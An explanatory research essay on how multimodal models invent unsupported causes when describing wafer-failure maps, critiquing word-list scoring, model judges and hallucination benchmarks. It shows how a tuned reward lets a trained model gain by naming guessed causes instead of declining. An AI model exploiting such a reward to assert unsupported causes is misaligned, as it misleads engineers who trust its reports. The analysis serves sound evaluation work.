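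Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by scoring each possible word by how uncertain the model's image processing was about it. In steps with a high score *E*, they multiplied each word's probability by e^(−α*E*), where α sets the strength. This cut one measure of hallucinated objects by 30%. It might not work for causes, because you can't tell from the image whether "etching" or "deposition" is the right word.

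To explain a cause, a model often has to associate a visible pattern with something it can't see. In a medical example from *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026), a reasoning model correctly identified the lungs in a chest X-ray, then added that oxygen exchange was reduced, which an X-ray can't show. The paper suggests that the model added this to complete its medical explanation. A model might likewise claim that etching was uneven to complete its explanation of an edge ring.

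### What splitting can guarantee

If the second component receives only the report, it has no other information about the image. It can still invent details, but a checker can find them by comparing its explanation with the report. This is easy when the report has fixed fields, as in the turbine system. With free text, the checker also has to recognise that phrases such as "a band along the rim" and "an edge ring" mean the same thing. This comparison doesn't catch errors in the report, so someone still has to compare a sample of reports with the images.

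No such check can establish the cause. An answer that attributes our edge ring to etching adds no visual details, so it passes even if etching wasn't the cause.

A split system does make it easier to supply the missing evidence. The second component already works from text, so a plant can give it equipment records along with the report, as *SemiFA* does. This component may also be more likely to decline to answer when it lacks evidence. Qiao and colleagues found that their reasoners often did so when a description contained too few clues. They counted this as a failure of the description, but declining to name a cause would be correct for an edge ring without any records.

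## Whether current tests can detect an invented cause

If an engineer shows a model a map with an edge ring and asks what caused it without supplying any records, a good answer is that the map alone doesn't show the cause. Xu and Lian's test would give that answer a very low score for cause, because the test mainly counts expected words and an answer that names no cause contains none of them.

### Scoring an answer by its words

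A program checks each answer against the map's rubric and counts the required and forbidden terms in it. If *C* is the share of the required terms and *n* is the number of forbidden ones, the score *D* for location, morphology or cause is

*H* = min(1, 1.5 × *C*)

*A* = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × *n*)

*D* = 0.6 × *H* + 0.4 × *A*

*H* measures coverage. It reaches 1 once an answer contains two thirds of the required terms, because there are many ways to word a good answer. *A* is meant to catch inventions. It starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 for each forbidden term, so any forbidden terms after the fourth do not lower it further.

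Suppose the rubric for an edge ring has five required terms for the cause, and an answer contains three of them. Then *C* is 0.6 and *H* is 0.9. If the answer also contains one forbidden term, *A* is 0.75 and the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84. With three forbidden terms, the score is 0.64.

Xu and Lian then had GPT-5-mini grade answers from 1 to 10 and searched for the settings that brought the program's scores closest to those grades. The search raised the weight on *H* to 0.9 and cut the weight on *A* to 0.1. The table shows the effect on our example, assuming each forbidden term still takes 0.25 off *A*.

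| Answer | Original weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 required terms, none forbidden | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 3 of 5 required terms, 1 forbidden | 0.84 | 0.885 |
| 3 of 5 required terms, 3 forbidden | 0.64 | 0.835 |
| No terms of either kind ("The map doesn't show the cause") | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With the tuned weights, an answer with three invented causes scores more than eight times as much as one that declines to guess.

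Tuning the weights also lowers how likely a guess must be to raise the score on average. Until an answer reaches the two-thirds limit, one more required term adds 0.27 to the tuned score, while a forbidden term subtracts 0.025. Adding a cause therefore raises the score on average if it has more than about an 8% chance of being on the required list. That threshold is 36% with the original weights, and it was 60% in the scoring Kang and colleagues used to teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions.

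Even 8% is too high for most guesses, because it assumes that the forbidden list includes every wrong cause. Xu and Lian print one complete rubric, for a map with a central cluster, an edge ring, a smaller cluster and a scratch. It forbids only two causes, "Photolithography misalignment" and "Over-etch". An answer could name a worn polishing pad or a contaminated chemical as the cause without a penalty. DeepSeek generated each list from a text about the map, without evidence of which other causes were false.

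Word lists can also penalise good answers. The same rubric forbids the word "Circular" for the map's morphology, although the map contains a ring. A program that only looks for terms also can't distinguish a cause the writer asserts from one the writer doubts or rules out. "Uneven etching caused the ring" and "Uneven etching is one possibility" would get the same credit for "etching".

### Which weights the model trained on

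The published scores seem to use the tuned settings. Xu and Lian originally planned to weight location at 0.4, morphology at 0.35 and cause at 0.25, because they considered causes more speculative. But the overall scores they report are plain averages of the three, as in the tuned version. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.365 for location, 0.343 for morphology and 0.297 for cause. The plain average is 0.335, which matches the published figure, while the original weights would give 0.340.

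It's less clear which weights they used for the reward in reinforcement learning. They write that matching the program to GPT-5-mini makes cheap automatic scoring possible during this training, which suggests they used the tuned weights. According to the model card on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, the reward adds points for plausible causes and subtracts them for unsupported or contradictory ones, but the card doesn't give the weights. In practice, the program can only subtract points for causes that someone forbade in advance.

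The card warns that wafer maps alone can't prove the true cause and that the model "may still hallucinate plausible but unsupported process causes". It also suggests a prompt that asks for location, morphology and possible causes in three separate parts, and tells the model not to claim a definite cause without enough information about the process. FriendliAI's card for the earlier version, which was only fine-tuned, also describes its causes as hypotheses. But the scoring program gives a hypothesis and a firm claim the same score, so the test can't show whether the model avoids claiming a definite cause when it lacks that information.

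### Agreement with the model judge

Even after tuning, the program's scores agreed only weakly with GPT-5-mini's grades. Their Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly they rank the answers, was 0.286. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

There are at least two possible reasons the search put so little weight on forbidden terms. GPT-5-mini may have given good grades to answers with invented causes, in which case the tuning reproduced those high grades. Or the forbidden lists may have been so short and unreliable that counting their terms helped little. To find out, people could grade a sample of the answers for invented causes and compare their grades with those from both methods. Without such a check, tuning a program to match a model judge is risky because the program will also learn to overlook the same errors as the judge.

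### What the published scores measure

Here are the average grades GPT-5-mini gave several models, and the program's scores for causes. The small model is the one Xu and Lian trained.

| Model | Location | Morphology | Cause | Cause, scored by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.086 | 7.028 | 7.333 | 0.434 |
| Small model after fine-tuning | 6.503 | 6.346 | 6.602 | 0.425 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 6.377 | 6.559 | 6.543 | 0.446 |
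| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 6.210 | 6.228 | 5.870 | 0.432 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.747 | 6.046 | 5.577 | 0.279 |
| Small model before fine-tuning | 3.957 | 3.565 | 3.818 | 0.287 |

The main problem with these results is that Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the reference answers and ranks first. Its best grade is for causes, although a map shows where the failures are but usually not why they happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same family, got a much lower grade for causes. But the program's scores for the two models were almost equal, so the difference may partly reflect bias in GPT-5-mini's grading.

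People checked Gemini's references by hand, but they had no factory records to confirm the causes, and neither did the experts in Ji and colleagues' test of chip defects.

The small model's grades are just as hard to interpret, because it learned from Gemini's causes and was then graded against them. Fine-tuning raised its grade for causes by 2.8 points, the same as for morphology and slightly more than for location (2.5). The maps contained no more evidence about causes than before, so much of this gain probably came from learning which causes Gemini tends to give. If Gemini attributed every edge ring in our hypothetical factory to etching, a small model that always did the same would get full marks while giving the wrong cause for half the rings.

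Reinforcement learning made little difference. The program's score for causes rose from 0.425 to 0.446, while GPT-5-mini's grade fell from 6.602 to 6.543. The test had 108 questions about causes, so if individual grades typically vary by 2 points, each average grade is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. The size of the test is also unclear, because Xu and Lian describe it as 31 maps with 186 questions in one place and as 54 maps with 324 questions in another.

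They also list four common types of error the small model makes, with wrong causes at 15%. The four types add up to only 69%. They don't explain the other 31%. "Wrong" here can only mean that an answer differed from the reference, so the list would omit any false cause that Gemini and the small model shared.

The other main gap is that no model was trained on text that mixes causes with descriptions. Xu and Lian compared the small model before and after reinforcement learning, and compared two model sizes, but both comparisons used the same kind of training text. High grades therefore can't show that separating descriptions from causes kept the model from conflating them, because a model trained on mixed text might have received the same grades.

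### What people count as a hallucination

Comparing answers with the image instead of with a reference text avoids some of these problems. Mickus and colleagues did this for SHEEP, a collection of 20,000 answers to questions about everyday images. Three people read each answer and marked the words that the image didn't support.

The annotation rules would catch many invented causes. Annotators were supposed to mark "Thailand" if an answer said an ordinary tropical beach was there, and "teacher" if nothing in the image indicated the man's job. By the same rule, they would mark "uneven etching" in a description of our wafer map. The rules do allow causes that the image supports, so "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the image shows a dismissal notice and a man packing up his office.

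Mickus and colleagues write that expressions of uncertainty shouldn't count as hallucinations, but this exempts only the hedge itself. They told annotators to leave the hedge unmarked and then judge whether the image supported the claim behind it. In "The ring is possibly due to uneven etching", annotators would skip "possibly" and still mark "uneven etching".

If annotators followed this rule, they would count an invented cause even when it was hedged. But the collection wouldn't show whether a model marks its guesses, because "possibly uneven etching" and "uneven etching" would count equally. A test of training data that marks guesses needs to record the claim and the hedge separately.

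SHEEP has no category for causes. Its labels cover invented content, wrong descriptions, misread text, wrong counts and "other", so a false cause would probably be labeled as invented content, along with objects that aren't in the image. Measuring how often models invent causes would require reviewing the marked passages again.

People also disagreed fairly often about whether an answer contained a hallucination at all. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for answers that people had written with deliberate mistakes. Those mistakes had to be discoverable from the image, so they were more likely to be wrong colours or counts than guesses about the past. Agreement on causes could well be lower, particularly if only some annotators know what usually produces an edge ring.

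Mickus and colleagues also used a model judge, Gemma 3 27B, but gave it different instructions. They define a hallucination as text that contradicts the image, although one of their categories includes invented actions. A judge that applied this definition literally would accept the etching claim, because nothing on the map contradicts it. On everyday images, Gemma chose the same label as at least one of the three annotators for only 46–57% of answers, depending on which model wrote them.

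### Three judges and one category for causes

RSHBench, the satellite-image test by Liu and colleagues, has a category for unjustified causes. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max) judged the answers, and an answer counted as hallucinated if at least two of them labeled it that way.

To check the judges, the researchers measured how often the third judge agreed when the other two agreed with each other. They also compared each judge with people on 100 answers. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement.

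| Judge | Agreed with the other two | Kappa | Agreed with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 0.86 | 95% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 0.81 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 0.57 | 67% | 0.32 |

Qwen3-Max's verdicts matched those of the other judges far more often than they matched people's. So agreement among models is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct, especially about causes, because the models may all have been trained on the same explanations of edge rings.

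Adding judges doesn't always help. If the three judges made their errors independently, their majority vote would agree with people on about 90% of answers, which is worse than GPT-5.2 alone. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the majority vote actually agreed with people.

These figures all measure whether an answer contained any hallucination. The paper reports no agreement figures for the type of error, and once the majority had flagged an answer, a single judge could add a type to it. The low rates for unjustified causes, at most 3.8%, could therefore depend on one judge's reading of the category.

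Still, this is the most useful existing method for finding causes in descriptions. The judges' instructions prohibit outside knowledge, so a judge that follows them should flag "uneven etching" even if it would usually attribute edge rings to etching. It should also flag mechanical handling as the cause of a scratch, although that would be right 90% of the time in our example. The method can count causes that the image doesn't establish, but it can't determine how many of them are wrong.

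### Scoring the explanation itself

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, developed two scores to help people decide whether to trust a model's answer about an image they can't see. An engineer looking at a wafer map can see the pattern but not its cause, and so faces a similar decision about whether to trust the model's explanation.

The first score, *visual fidelity*, is the share of an explanation's visual details that GPT-4o confirms. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, then answers them from the image. For example, given "The failed chips form a closed ring at the edge, so the cause is uneven etching", it might ask whether there is a ring, whether the ring is closed and whether it is at the edge. If all three answers are yes, the explanation scores 1. The questions may never test the cause, because GPT-4o is instructed to ask about visual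 details.

The second score, *contrastiveness*, measures how well an explanation rules out other answers, and it is more promising for causes. A program first hides the answer, which leaves "The failed chips form a closed ring at the edge, so the cause is ___". Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each possible answer:

contrastiveness = P(text implies the chosen answer) ÷ sum of P(text implies each possible answer)

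If the text implies etching, deposition and wet processing with a probability of 0.3 each, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 0.33. For a scratch, the probabilities might be 0.9 for mechanical handling and 0.05 for each of two alternatives, which gives a score of 0.9. The engineer would know from a low score that the ring doesn't point to any one cause.

This only works if somebody supplies the right alternatives. If the list for the ring contained only etching and mechanical handling, etching would look like a safe conclusion. The model that estimates the probabilities also needs some knowledge of chip-making. And adding an unsupported detail can raise an explanation's score. For example, "gas flow was uneven at the edge" favours etching, but nobody can check it on the map.

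He et al. tested both scores with three models on three sets of questions, measuring how much higher the average score was for right answers than for wrong ones. Across all the tests, the difference was 0.106 for visual fidelity, 0.119 for contrastiveness and 0.161 for the two multiplied together. The difference for the combined score was much larger on everyday photographs (0.301) than on specialist exam questions (0.126).

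It worked worst, at 0.056, on photographs taken by blind people, where the questions had no fixed set of answers and GPT-4o had to make up the alternatives. The reference answers were part of the problem. An expert reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's answers that were marked wrong despite high visual fidelity, and found 12 of them valid. In one case, the reference was "tall buildings" and the model had correctly answered "downtown Toronto". Unreliable references would make it just as hard to evaluate any score for wafer causes.

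Visual details are fairly easy to check automatically. Experts judged 95% of GPT-4o's answers to its own questions correct. Contrastiveness is harder to check, even for people. Two experts agreed only moderately on it (kappa 0.46), but agreed more on visual fidelity (kappa 0.68).

The scores did help people judge whether a model's answer was right. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the image. On everyday photographs, showing them the combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Scores that better matched the model's real chance of being right helped people more. So an accurate "50%" next to "etching" could be useful to an engineer even if the model can't name the cause any more reliably.

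### The missing experiment

None of these methods shows whether separating description from explanation in the training text reduces invented causes. To test this, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on texts that differ only in how they treat causes. Here are four versions of the text for one edge ring.

| Version | Text about the ring |
|---|---|
| Mixed | "Uneven etching caused the ring at the edge." |
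| Separated | "There is a ring at the edge" in answer to what is visible, and "Uneven etching" in answer to why it happened |
| Marked | "There is a ring at the edge. Possible cause, not visible on the map: uneven etching." |
| Removed | "There is a ring at the edge." |

Every version should use the same maps, descriptions and guessed causes, except the last, which leaves out the causes. Yanuka and colleagues found that removing random details from captions reduces false claims by itself, so the last version should get extra sentences of description to make up the lost length. In the separated version, the answers about location and shape should come only from texts that never mention a cause. A further version could replace "possible cause" with a measured frequency, such as "etching, about 50%". It needs to be separate from the marked version because it adds information as well as a warning.

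Researchers could train each version several times with different random starting points, so they don't mistake chance differences for effects of the text. They would then measure three things.

This part of the test measures how often a model names a cause when nobody asked for one. Each model describes new wafer maps in response to "What is visible?" and "Tell me about this wafer", with no warning against speculation. Raters who don't know which version wrote each answer count the answers that name a cause, and record separately whether each one is hedged. The word "scratch" alone shouldn't count as naming a cause. If mixed text leads to causes in 80% of descriptions and separated text in 2%, as in our earlier example, 100 maps would be plenty. Telling 2% from 5% would take about 600 maps per version. Researchers could do this part now with the public maps, because it doesn't need confirmed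 causes.

**Accuracy when asked for the cause.** Each model answers "Why did it happen?" for wafers with confirmed causes. The results should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for rings and scratches. Otherwise, a model could look better just because the test contains more scratches. Models trained on the separated and mixed versions will probably be about equally accurate, because both versions contain the same guesses. Distinguishing 45% accuracy from 50% takes roughly 1,600 rings per version, though fewer may be enough if every model answers about the same wafers.

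To test calibration, each model also gives a probability for every possible cause. Suppose one model answers "etching 50%, deposition 30%, wet processing 20%" for every ring, and another always answers "etching 95%". If etching causes half the rings, both models' top answer is right half the time, but the first model's confidence matches its accuracy and the second's is 45 points too high. A score that counts only right answers would be the same for both.

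He and colleagues' comparison of scores for right and wrong answers would be harder to interpret here. On identical rings, a model has no basis for being more confident when it happens to be right, so the difference should be about zero. If 60% of the wafers have rings and 40% have scratches, a perfectly calibrated model would average 72% confidence on its right answers and 55% on its wrong ones, a difference of 0.17 that looks poor despite the model's calibration.

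The hardest part is getting the confirmed causes. A plant could collect them from repairs and follow-up tests, but engineers may investigate unusual or expensive failures more often than ordinary ones, so it would be better to investigate a random sample. A plant could also run test wafers through tools with deliberately wrong settings. The cause of each ring would then be certain, but the engineers would be choosing how many rings came from each fault. If they made equal numbers from all three faults, "etching 50%" would look overconfident in the test even though it was right for the factory, so they would have to weight the results to match the factory's usual mix.
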